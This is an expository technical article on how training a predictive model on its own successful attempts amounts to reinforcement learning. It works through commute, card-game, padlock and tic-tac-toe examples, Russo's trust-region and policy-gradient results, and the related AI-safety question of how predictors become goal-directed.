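# Training a Predictor on Its Own Successes: When Repeated Self-Imitation Becomes Reinforcement Learning

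## Predicting, conditioning on success, and why imitation has a ceiling

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded behavior. Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the results, and adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Engineers can connect the two by training a model to predict behavior, letting it act on its predictions, training it to imitate the attempts that succeeded, and letting it act again. Every training step is imitation, but the cycle raises the success rate, as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would.

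The procedure is common, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes versions of it in language models that train on their own correct answers and in robots that learn from their own successful practice. It also matters for AI safety, because a model that began as a predictor may end up pursuing a goal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) presents its study of the procedure as groundwork for understanding how systems built on predictive models become able to optimize for a goal.

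### A journey to work

Suppose an app records how newcomers to a town travel to an office that opens at nine. Half of them take the bus and half take the train. The bus arrives on time three days in five. The train runs only to a junction, where travelers change to either an express or a stopping train. The express arrives on time four days in five, and the stopping train never does. The newcomers do not know this, and only a quarter of those at the junction board the express.

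A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation (or "state") $s$. This probability is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The newcomers' policy, $\pi_0$, gives the bus and the train probability 0.5 each at the front door, and the express 0.25 at the junction. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt from start to end, such as front door, train, junction, express, office. The *reward* is the score for an attempt, here 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late.

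The *Q-value* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected reward after taking that action and then following a given policy. When the reward is always 1 or 0, this is the chance of success. The bus has a Q-value of 0.6. The train has a Q-value of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is low only because most newcomers then board the wrong train at the junction. The *value* of a situation, $V(s)$, is the average Q-value over the actions the policy takes there. At the front door it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so 40% of newcomers arrive on time.

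*Behavior cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the actions in a dataset. With enough records, a cloned policy matches $\pi_0$. It takes the bus half the time, boards the express on a quarter of the occasions when it reaches the junction, and arrives on time on 40% of days.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A predictor becomes an agent when someone carries out the actions it predicts. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves and can therefore play chess by generating them. A model of the newcomers can commute in the same way, but only as badly as they do. One way to get better commuting from it is to change the question from "what does a newcomer do here?" to "what did a newcomer do here, given that the newcomer went on to arrive on time?"

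*Success conditioning* means acting on the answer to the second question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, supplies that answer. The probability of an action given success equals the probability of the action, times the probability of success given the action, divided by the overall probability of success. In the notation above, the new policy $\pi_+$ is

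$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Conditioning on success multiplies each action's old probability by $Q/V$, the ratio of that action's chance of success to the average chance. Actions that do better than average become more likely, and those that do worse become less likely. If every action in a situation has the same chance of success, or if the old policy always takes the same action, the ratio is 1 for every action the policy takes, so the probabilities don't change.

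At the front door, the bus goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the train falls to 0.25. At the junction, where $V$ is 0.2, the express goes from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1. The new policy therefore arrives on time with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65, up from 0.4. (Russo proves that an exact step of this kind never lowers the success rate, a result that the section on filtered behavior cloning takes up.)

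Conditioning on success requires only counting, not estimating a Q-value. Of every 100 newcomers, 30 arrive on time by bus and 10 by train, so 75% of the punctual ones took the bus. There are two ways to build this policy. *Filtered behavior cloning* discards the late journeys and clones the rest. The other method keeps every journey, labels each with its outcome, trains one model on all of them, and supplies the label "on time" when the model acts. With unlimited data and a perfect model, both methods produce the same policy. Russo points out that language models fit the same scheme: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and success might be a correct final answer.

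### The Decision Transformer

The best-known system of the labeling kind is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses the neural-network design behind GPT language models. It represents each trajectory as a sequence that repeats three items: the *return-to-go*, meaning the total reward still to come; the situation; and the action. The network learns to predict the actions. To make it act, the user enters a desired return, such as 1 for success, executes the action the network predicts, subtracts any reward received, and continues with the remainder. The method is *offline*, meaning that the network trains once on a fixed dataset, to which its own attempts are never added. A separate section covers online versions, which do retrain on their own attempts.

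A test called Key-to-Door shows how much a single offline pass can achieve. The agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. It gets a reward only when it reaches the door with the key. Chen and colleagues trained on trajectories of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time.

| Method | Success after 1,000 random trajectories | Success after 10,000 |
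|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Filtered behavior cloning | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |

The near-tie between the last two rows is what we would expect from the Bayes argument. This expectation also held up in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, where Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared the two methods on simulated walking and running tasks that gave reward only at the end. Filtered cloning with a small, simple network did better on seven of nine datasets, and the Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train. Omori and colleagues argue that when reward comes only at the end, the return-to-go does little more than mark which trajectories were good, which a filter also does.

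Requesting a particular return creates a problem that conditioning on plain success does not. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that the resulting policy obeys the same formula, but with the chance of getting exactly the requested return in place of $Q$. An action can have a good chance of a very high return and still be poor on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling game in which one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. The sure payment is the best choice, but a model that conditions on a high return learns to gamble, because the trajectories with the highest returns all come from lucky gambles, and more data does not change this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the method finds near-optimal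 policies only when the environment is nearly deterministic, the user knows what return to request, and that return occurs in the data.

### Three limits under one name

The *imitation ceiling*, the supposed limit that an imitator can be no better than what it imitates, can mean at least three different things. Much of the disagreement over whether self-imitation can exceed the ceiling depends on which limit people have in mind. Each limit has a different value in the commute example.

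**The average-skill limit.** A cloned policy performs about as well as the average of the people or programs that produced its data, which is 40% for the newcomers. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the performance of behavior cloning as fully reliant on dataset quality. This limit applies to plain cloning, but it is the weakest of the three because conditioning on success can overcome it without any loop. One application of the formula raised performance on the commute from 40% to 65%, and Key-to-Door went from 3.1% to about 95%. Conditioning only needs some variation in the data, with better choices appearing more often among the successes. The claim that a model "cannot exceed its training data" is therefore wrong if it refers to the data's average.

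**The later-moves limit.** The conditioned policy still takes the bus three times out of four. This is a mistake, because the policy always boards the express when it gets to the junction, so it would succeed 80% of the time by train and only 60% by bus. The formula favors the bus because it uses the Q-values of the newcomers, most of whom went wrong after taking the train. The system therefore picks its current action as if a less competent agent were going to pick the later ones, which Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*. This makes the system too cautious, and it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

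Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model does not remove the mismatch, because the model's prediction was already correct. Most punctual newcomers did take the bus. Requesting a better outcome does not reliably help either. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an environment with no randomness in which the better first action leads to a place where a correct move earns 1 point, but the policy behind the data makes that move only one time in ten. The worse first action leads to a place where a correct move earns half a point, and the policy makes that move half the time. For any total that both routes can reach, most of the trajectories with that total began with the worse action. Only a request for a total that the worse route cannot reach would single out the better route, and in a 20-step task fewer than one in ten billion trajectories has such a total.

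Conditioning on whole trajectories causes this failure, since the data are adequate. *Dynamic programming*, the family of methods that computes Q-values backward from the end of a task, would use the newcomers' records to identify the express as the right choice at the junction. It would then value the train at 0.8 and always take it. Combining good parts of different trajectories is called *stitching*, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that return-conditioned methods cannot do it in general, even with infinite data.

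**The missing-actions limit.** Suppose cycling would get a traveler to the office on time every day, but no newcomer has ever tried it. Then $\pi_0$ gives cycling probability zero, and success conditioning leaves it at zero because it only multiplies each probability by a ratio. Success conditioning therefore never adds to a policy's *support*, the set of actions to which the policy gives more than zero probability. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove under fairly general assumptions that repeated use of the exact formula converges to the best performance available within the starting policy's support. For the commute, that is 80%, by train and express, which is below the 100% that cycling would achieve. Other offline methods face a version of the same limit. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement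 learning, lists among the field's standard assumptions that the data cover the key pairs of situation and action with sufficient probability.

In practice the support has no sharp edge, because a language model gives nearly every token some tiny probability. But an action with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a thousand attempts, and a filter cannot keep a success that never occurred. Even with exact probabilities, a rare action becomes more likely only slowly, because no Q-value here exceeds 1, so a single round can multiply a probability by at most $1/V$, or 2.5 at the newcomers' front door. Neural networks also generalize between similar situations, which can let them do somewhat better than their data. Chen and colleagues report that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could prompt the Decision Transformer with returns above the highest in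 its data, and they take this as a sign that it sometimes extrapolates.

### Goal-directedness, and the question

*Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system's behavior is explained by its choosing whatever best serves some goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* as how well we can predict the system's behavior by assuming that it is optimizing a particular objective.

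Many policies score well on an easy task, so a high score is weak evidence that a system is aiming at anything. A low score can come from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that an agent which makes full use of limited capabilities is fully goal-directed, even though it solves the task imperfectly. Scores also can't distinguish a traveler who takes the express out of habit from one who would switch as soon as the timetable changed, because both have the same record. Researchers disagree about whether any measure can settle such cases, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that none can do so objectively.

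Everything so far concerns one round. In a second round, the conditioned policy commutes for a month, and its journeys replace the newcomers' in the records. Everyone who reaches the junction now boards the express, so the train's Q-value in the new records is 0.8, while the bus's is still 0.6. The formula, which had cut the train's share from 50% to 25%, now raises it to about 31%, and further rounds raise it more. The new data correct the mistaken view of the later moves but do not help with cycling.

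The commute is an easy case because it has one goal, exact probabilities and unlimited records. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that when one policy serves several goals, repeating the procedure can make it worse at reaching them. Each method therefore has to be checked separately to see whether repeating the loop removes an imitation ceiling, and whether that ceiling is average skill, poor later moves or missing actions.

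## Three small games: a predictor retrained on its own play

Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can predict its training data perfectly and still act badly, for two reasons. One is predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model wrongly predicts its own later moves. This error kept the commuting model on the bus. The other is *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which a model treats an action it chose as evidence about facts it cannot observe. They claim that retraining the model on its own attempts fixes both problems, and they support this claim with a card game, a padlock and tic-tac-toe.

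### The card game

A player lays down three cards, one per round, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. A sequence that opens with a diamond and contains a heart always loses.

The training data come from players who choose at random. In every eight of their games, on average, four open with a heart and two of those win. The other four open with a diamond, and only the one that continues with two more diamonds wins. One winner in three therefore opened with a diamond, so a model that conditions on winning opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time. The model always follows a diamond with two more, because no other continuation won, so it would win every game if it always opened with a diamond. On the first move it therefore does worse than the random players, who open with a diamond half the time.

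In a follow-up, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) describe the fault as selecting actions by how well they would work if the players in the data, rather than the model itself, made the later choices.

Retraining helps because the model then becomes the player in the data. Douglas and colleagues calculate only the first round. The later rows below come from applying the same Bayes formula by hand.

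| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of opening with a diamond | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

After the first round, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond. They are 1 to 2 after the first round, 1 to 1 after the second, then 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. By the tenth round they are 256 to 1, and the policy wins 99.8% of its games. The largest gain comes from the first round, which makes play of the second and third cards perfect but makes the opening worse. The second round only returns the opening to the random players' odds.

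The random players' records already contained all of this. Karwowski and Douglas prove that when the result of each move is certain, as here, *k* rounds of retraining produce the same policy as conditioning the original data once on a success that is *k* times as demanding. In the card game, this means drawing the prize for each recorded game *k* times and keeping only the games that win every draw. With four draws, out of every eight games, the one triple-diamond game always survives and an average of a quarter of a game survives from the four heart games, so the odds are 4 to 1, as in the last row of the table.

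### What the theorem guarantees

Douglas and colleagues show that the card game is typical. They prove in Theorem 3.6 that if we start from a policy $\pi_0$ and keep replacing it with its success-conditioned version, the policies converge to an optimal one. The theorem assumes finitely many situations, actions and steps, and a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. It also assumes that $\pi_0$ gives every action a nonzero probability (full support) and that each round conditions exactly, as a perfect model with unlimited attempts would.

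The proof works backward from the last move. Nothing follows that move, so an action $a$ has the same chance of success, $p(a)$, in every round. After $k$ rounds, the ratio between two actions is

$$\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\right)^k.$$

If $a$ is better than $b$, this ratio grows without limit and the probability of $b$ approaches zero. Once the last move is close to optimal, the chances of success at the move before it stabilize. The same argument then applies to that move, and to each earlier move back to the opening.

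Exact conditioning is a strong assumption, even in a game this small. In a sample of 20 random games, there is about a 7% chance that none includes three diamonds. A model that simply counts winners would then always open with a heart, never play a diamond again, and win half its games forever.

The proof also contains a stronger claim, that equally good actions keep the ratio they started with. This is true of the last move but false of earlier ones. Suppose we change the game so that a heart opening always wins. Both openings are now optimal if the player continues well, and the random players choose them equally often. But the first round of conditioning cuts the diamond's share to 1/5, because most random players who opened with a diamond went on to lose. After that round, both openings always win, so later rounds change nothing. The final policy is optimal, as the theorem guarantees,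 but it permanently favors the heart opening, even though it no longer makes the mistakes that caused diamond openings to lose.

### Mistaking a guess for a clue

Unlike incoherence, which is an error about later moves, auto-suggestive delusion is an error about hidden facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how it arises when a model imitates an expert who knows something the model does not.

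Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise. The trader buys before rises and sells before falls, so every trade makes a profit. A model trains on the trades and profits but never sees what the trader saw. It correctly predicts that the trader is equally likely to buy or sell, and that a profit will follow either way.

Now suppose the model does the trading. It buys or sells at random and then predicts a profit with certainty, although its real chance is one half. The trader's purchases were evidence that the price would rise because the trader had private knowledge, which the model lacks when it buys. That knowledge is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. A system can learn about the world from the effects of its own actions, but not from the mere fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues express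 the difference between the trader's purchases and the model's with a notation from the study of causation. The chance of profit given that we see a purchase, $P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy})$, is 1. The chance given that someone without the trader's knowledge buys, $P(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy}))$, is 1/2.

The error gets worse over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's multiplies the odds that a machine is the best one by six each time it plays it. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but this imitator doubles them after a losing pull. In three runs of 20 pulls, it settled on a wrong machine twice. An imitator that learned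 only from the payouts ended up on the best machine in all three of its runs.

If the learning is exact, one round of retraining fixes the trader's delusion. Half of the model's purchases lose money, so a model trained on those results predicts that half will make a profit. But it doesn't trade any better, because it still lacks the expert's information. This limit is different from average skill, poor later moves or missing actions.

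The correction also requires outcomes from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is Maxwell, then treats its own sentence as evidence and repeats the name with more confidence. Training on such text would entrench the guess, and only checking whether Maxwell wrote the paper would correct it.

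### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues tested this cure on a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. A player flips one switch per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The model could learn the first ten positions but only guess the rest. In its training data, the lock always opened once an expert had finished setting the last five switches, so the model predicted that its own guesses would work too.

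The researchers then let the model play, labeled each attempt as a success or failure, and trained it further on the results. They measured delusion as the *KL divergence* between the model's predicted probabilities that the lock has opened and the true ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
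|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random attempts only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure fell by a factor of almost eight, but the success rate barely changed. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins in 10,240 games (1,667, 1,746 and 5). If the test used that many games, the retrained model's 79 extra wins could well be due to chance.

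Douglas and colleagues expected the retrained model to open more locks by trying more combinations, but the results show little sign of this. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tries six of the 32 possible settings of those five, which would open 18.75% of locks. Both versions of the model scored slightly below that. The retrained model may have learned that one pass through the five switches usually fails, without learning to make another pass.

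The last row shows why starting from imitation still helped. Random practice almost never opens the lock, so a model that learns from it alone has few successes to copy. A model that starts from the experts' games learns the ten fixed positions easily and has only a false belief left to correct.

### Tic-tac-toe

The third game tests incoherence. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model, similar to the Decision Transformer, on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then asked it for a win against an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them, and repeated the cycle. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. The last row of the table gives the KL divergence between the model's play when asked for a win and its play with no request.

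| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a win, moving first | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Asked for a win, moving second | 0.6150 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| No request, moving first | 0.5725 | 0.7250 | 0.7675 |
| Gap between the two, moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |

The first round clearly helped. The second added 0.01 to the first-player score, which is small enough to be noise in a test of 2,000 games. In the row without a request, the model scored 0.725 after one round, close to the 0.7125 it had previously reached only when asked for a win. The next request for a win therefore started from about the level that the earlier request had reached.

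However, incoherence may not explain the whole improvement. The original dataset lists every possible game once, but under random play, a particular game that ends in five moves is 24 times as likely as a particular game that lasts all nine. Retraining on real games therefore also taught the model how the random opponent behaves, and that alone could have raised its score. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

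Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by the gap between requested and unrequested play. In the experiment, this gap fell and then rose again, so the results show better play without showing greater coherence. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that the gap vanishes in the limit.

Karwowski and Douglas later replaced this measure with one that separates coherence from skill. At its standard setting, a policy is coherent if it chooses each action in proportion to that action's chance of success when the same policy makes the later moves. In the card game, a diamond opening wins twice as often as a heart once the later cards are right, so the coherent policy opens with a diamond 2/3 of the time. The loop reaches this policy in round three. Later rounds move away from it and win more often, so incoherence falls to zero and then rises while success keeps improving. Karwowski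 and Douglas found the same fall and rise in their own calculations. But across 140 small random problems, success and coherence usually improved together over the first four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.978. These problems had at most 122 situations, and the calculations used exact tables instead of neural networks.

### Signs of the two flaws in language models

Both papers leave language models to future work, but several later experiments bear on their claims. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up one number per turn in a given list. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models made mistakes at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. We would expect this from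 a predictor that infers the player's competence from the record and then plays at that level.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is consistent with the idea that training on outcomes removes the effect. But Sinha and colleagues point out that these models also run without their reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns. Removing earlier turns also helped ordinary models, so the result can't be attributed to the training alone.

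*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the padlock. It trained a language-model agent to estimate at each step whether its attempt would succeed, and scored the estimates against the outcomes. Before training, the estimates were little better than chance. Afterwards, a step from a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a step from a failed one 68% to 85% of the time, depending on the environment. Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. The agent still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which the padlock model needed to do to know when to try again.

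A model can discount its own actions as evidence only if it can tell them apart from everyone else's. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models can do this. Their uncertainty about the next word is three to four times lower on their own text than on other text, whereas models that have only learned to predict text don't respond differently to their own. In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect appeared after fine-tuning on a fixed set of responses, before the model had trained on any of its own attempts. So a model can learn to recognize its own text without being retrained on it, but it may still treat that text as evidence.

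Studies of confidence fit delusion better than incoherence. An incoherent agent expects to play badly later, so it should underestimate its chances. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models overestimate their success, and that Claude models become more overconfident as they work through a multi-step coding task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judge their success less accurately after finishing a task than before starting it. Both results look like a model taking its own work as evidence that the work is right. They don't rule out incoherence, because a model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it chooses actions.

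### Keeping the flaws on purpose

Douglas and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that developers might want to preserve these flaws to limit what a model can do. A developer would design the training data so that the model simulates capable agents who are wrong about what they control, or about which long plans they could carry out. The advantage is that the limit would still hold in a larger model.

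This safeguard looks weak, mainly because it is easy to undo. Training a model on its own scored attempts is a standard way to make it more useful, and in the card game one round of this raised the success rate from 3/8 to 2/3. Even without retraining, someone could get a similar effect by generating many complete attempts and keeping the best, since Karwowski and Douglas show that stronger selection can replace repeated rounds.

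The limit is also a poor safeguard against harm. Incoherence steers a model away from plans that the agents in its data usually botched, whether a cyberattack or a difficult proof, but it doesn't prevent harm that takes one easy step. Delusion could increase the risk, because the deluded trader is certain of a profit whatever it does, and a model that confident is more likely to act when it should stop and check.

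The proposal makes most sense for a model that its developer uses only for prediction and never trains on outcomes. Even then, the developer would have to check that the limit was still in place. One way to check, based on the card game, could be to give the model tasks in which the best opening works only if competent moves follow, and see whether it starts to choose that opening.

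## Filtered behavior cloning: what one round of copying successes achieves

The first round of retraining brought the largest gain in both the card game and tic-tac-toe. Filtered behavior cloning on a fixed set of recorded attempts stops after that round.

Omori and colleagues measured the effect using a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube or sort objects into containers. The recordings came from reinforcement-learning agents at several stages of training, and more than four in five of the recorded attempts failed.

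| Task | Successful recordings | Success after cloning everything | Success after cloning successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 244 of 1,500 | 46% | 94% |
| Sorting objects | 716 of 3,900 | 45% | 84% |

Each score is the best the method reached during training, which inflates the scores in both columns. The data may also have suited filtering. The better-trained agents presumably produced most of the successes, so discarding the failures also removed most of the weaker agents' attempts.

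Russo shows exactly what determines the size of this gain in an idealized case, where the new policy perfectly copies the actions in successful attempts.

### How much one round gains

The *advantage* of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how far its chance of success lies above or below the average for that situation. With this notation, the Bayes formula for the success-conditioned policy becomes

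$$\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = 1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

An action whose chance of success is 20% above average therefore becomes 20% more likely. Russo measures how much the choice of action matters with a quantity called *action-influence*:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where the old policy draws the actions. Action-influence is zero if the old policy always does the same thing, or if everything it does works equally well.

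Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- **The relative improvement.** This is the percentage by which the chance of success rises if the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones.
- **The size of the policy change.** Russo measures it by the *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2(\pi_+ \| \pi_0) = \sum_a (\pi_+(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s))^2 / \pi_0(a \mid s)$, which squares each action's relative change in probability and averages the results under the old policy.
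- **The action-influence.**

The relative improvement equals the chi-squared divergence because both are the average of $(A/V)^2$ under the old policy. The relative change in an action's probability is $A/V$, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of that change squared. The relative improvement is the average of the same change multiplied by the relative advantage, which is also $A/V$.

The commute from the first section illustrates the identity. At the front door, the bus and the train have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.2, so the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the action-influence is 0.25. One better choice there, followed by the newcomers' usual moves, raises the chance of arriving on time by 25%, from 0.4 to 0.5. At the junction, where the express usually arrives on time and the stopping train never does, the action-influence is 3, and the chance of arriving on time rises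 by 300%, from 0.2 to 0.8.

The gain over the whole journey depends on how often the new policy reaches each situation. Writing $\rho$ for the overall success rate and $d_+(s)$ for the new policy's expected number of visits to $s$, Russo shows that

$$\rho(\pi_+) - \rho(\pi_0) = \sum_s d_+(s)\, V(s)\, I(s).$$

In the commute example, the front door contributes 1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The junction, which the new policy reaches on a quarter of days, contributes 0.25 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.15. Together they add up to the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.65.

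Russo suggests using the identity to estimate the gain before running the new model. Since the size of the policy change equals the improvement, a developer could compare the old and new models' probabilities on the recorded successes. But this estimate assumes that the new policy visits each situation as often as the old one did. In the commute example, it would predict a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, because it would count the large gain at the junction on half of all days, although the new policy goes there only half as often as the old one. A small policy change reliably indicates a small first-order gain, but a large change can considerably overstate the actual gain.

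### When copying successes achieves almost nothing

Russo illustrates the method's weakness with a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505. The old policy plays each half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

Of the successes, 49.5% came from the first machine and 50.5% from the second. The new policy plays the machines in those proportions, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always playing the second machine would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.505, so the round closed only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement of 0.00005 / 0.5.

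Copying successes trains the new policy to play each machine as often as it appears among the old policy's wins, which is barely different from how often the old policy played it overall. A method that instead estimated the two payout rates could switch to the better machine as soon as it had enough data to tell them apart.

The absolute gap between two actions matters less than the gap relative to the average. If the machines paid out with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015, they would still be one percentage point apart, but three quarters of the wins would come from the better one. A filter therefore separates good actions from bad ones most sharply on tasks where success is rare. It also needs more attempts on those tasks, in this case about 10,000 to obtain 100 successes.

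### The optimization problem behind the filter

Russo proves that filtered cloning exactly solves a standard kind of reinforcement-learning problem, even though its users neither estimate values nor write down an objective to maximize.

The problem belongs to the *trust-region* family, whose best-known members are the algorithms TRPO and PPO. These methods estimate how much a new policy would improve on the old one, using data from the old one. Such an estimate is accurate only for similar policies, so they look for the largest estimated improvement within a limited distance. The estimate is

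$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d_0(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a),$$

where $d_0(s)$ is the old policy's expected number of visits to $s$. It is called a *first-order* improvement because it leaves out the effect of the new policy visiting different situations. Russo's theorem is that the success-conditioned policy $\pi_+$ solves

$$\max_\pi\ L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_0^+(s)\, \chi^2(\pi \| \pi_0) \;\le\; \sum_s d_0^+(s)\, I(s),$$

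where $d_0^+(s)$ counts the old policy's visits to $s$ during successful attempts only. In words, copying successes gives the largest first-order improvement available to any policy within a certain chi-squared distance of the old one, and the action-influence in the data sets that distance.

The proof rearranges the objective into an average of products, each being an action's relative change in probability times its relative advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a fixed total amount of change, this average is largest when the changes are proportional to the advantages. Success conditioning meets this condition because it makes each action's relative change equal to its relative advantage.

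The proof also shows how much the theorem depends on the choice of distance. Changing the probabilities by two or ten times the relative advantage would also solve a trust-region problem of this kind, with a larger limit, as long as no probability became negative. In the two-armed bandit, a step 100 times as long would move all the probability to the better machine. So Russo's result justifies the direction in which copying successes moves a policy, but not the length of the step, which is far too short in the bandit.

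The chi-squared distance tightly limits how much the method can increase the probability of rare actions. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in a million times. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the new policy can take it at most about once in a thousand times. Other trust-region methods measure the distance from the new policy to the old one by KL divergence, and a limit of 1 would then allow about one time in ten. The chi-squared limit leaves much more room to drop actions. The new policy can put all its probability on one action if the old policy took that action fairly often. Copying successes therefore readily narrows behavior and hardly ever broadens it, which is the missing-actions limit in another form.

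### Why copying fresh successes is a policy gradient

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters $\theta$ in small steps. A *policy gradient* step moves them in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Ronald Williams published the oldest such method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Russo shows that one small step of imitation on fresh successes moves the parameters in exactly the same direction.

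Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy produces trajectory $\tau$, and let $R(\tau)$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The success rate is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$ over all trajectories. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla \rho = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \rho\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \mid \text{success}\big].$$

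The second equality holds because failures contribute zero to the average. The last expectation is the direction in which imitation moves the parameters, because imitating the successes means raising the log-probability of the actions in them. (The environment's own probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out.) Dividing by $\rho$ gives Russo's identity:

$$\text{imitation step on fresh successes} = \frac{1}{\rho}\, \nabla \rho.$$

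We can check this with the bandit. Let $q$ be the probability of playing the better machine. The success rate is 0.495 + 0.01$q$, so its slope is 0.01. The imitation objective is 0.505 log $q$ + 0.495 log(1 − $q$). Its slope at $q$ = 0.5 is 0.02, which is the success rate's slope, 0.01, divided by the success rate, 0.5.

Filtered cloning can be reinforcement learning even though it learns nothing from failures. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 also ignores them, since it multiplies each trajectory's contribution by its reward. A developer who gathers new successes before every step is therefore running REINFORCE, and any concern about what policy gradients do to a model's goals applies equally to that form of self-imitation.

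With a single task, the factor $1/\rho$ only rescales the step, but with many tasks it can also change their relative weights, as Davis and Recht (2025) explain in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Suppose a language model answers one question correctly half the time and another 1% of the time. If the developer collects equally many correct answers to each, the gradients are divided by 0.5 and 0.01, so the harder question gets 50 times as much weight, relative to the easier one, as it does under REINFORCE. If the developer instead samples equally many attempts at each question and pools the correct answers, the extra weight disappears.

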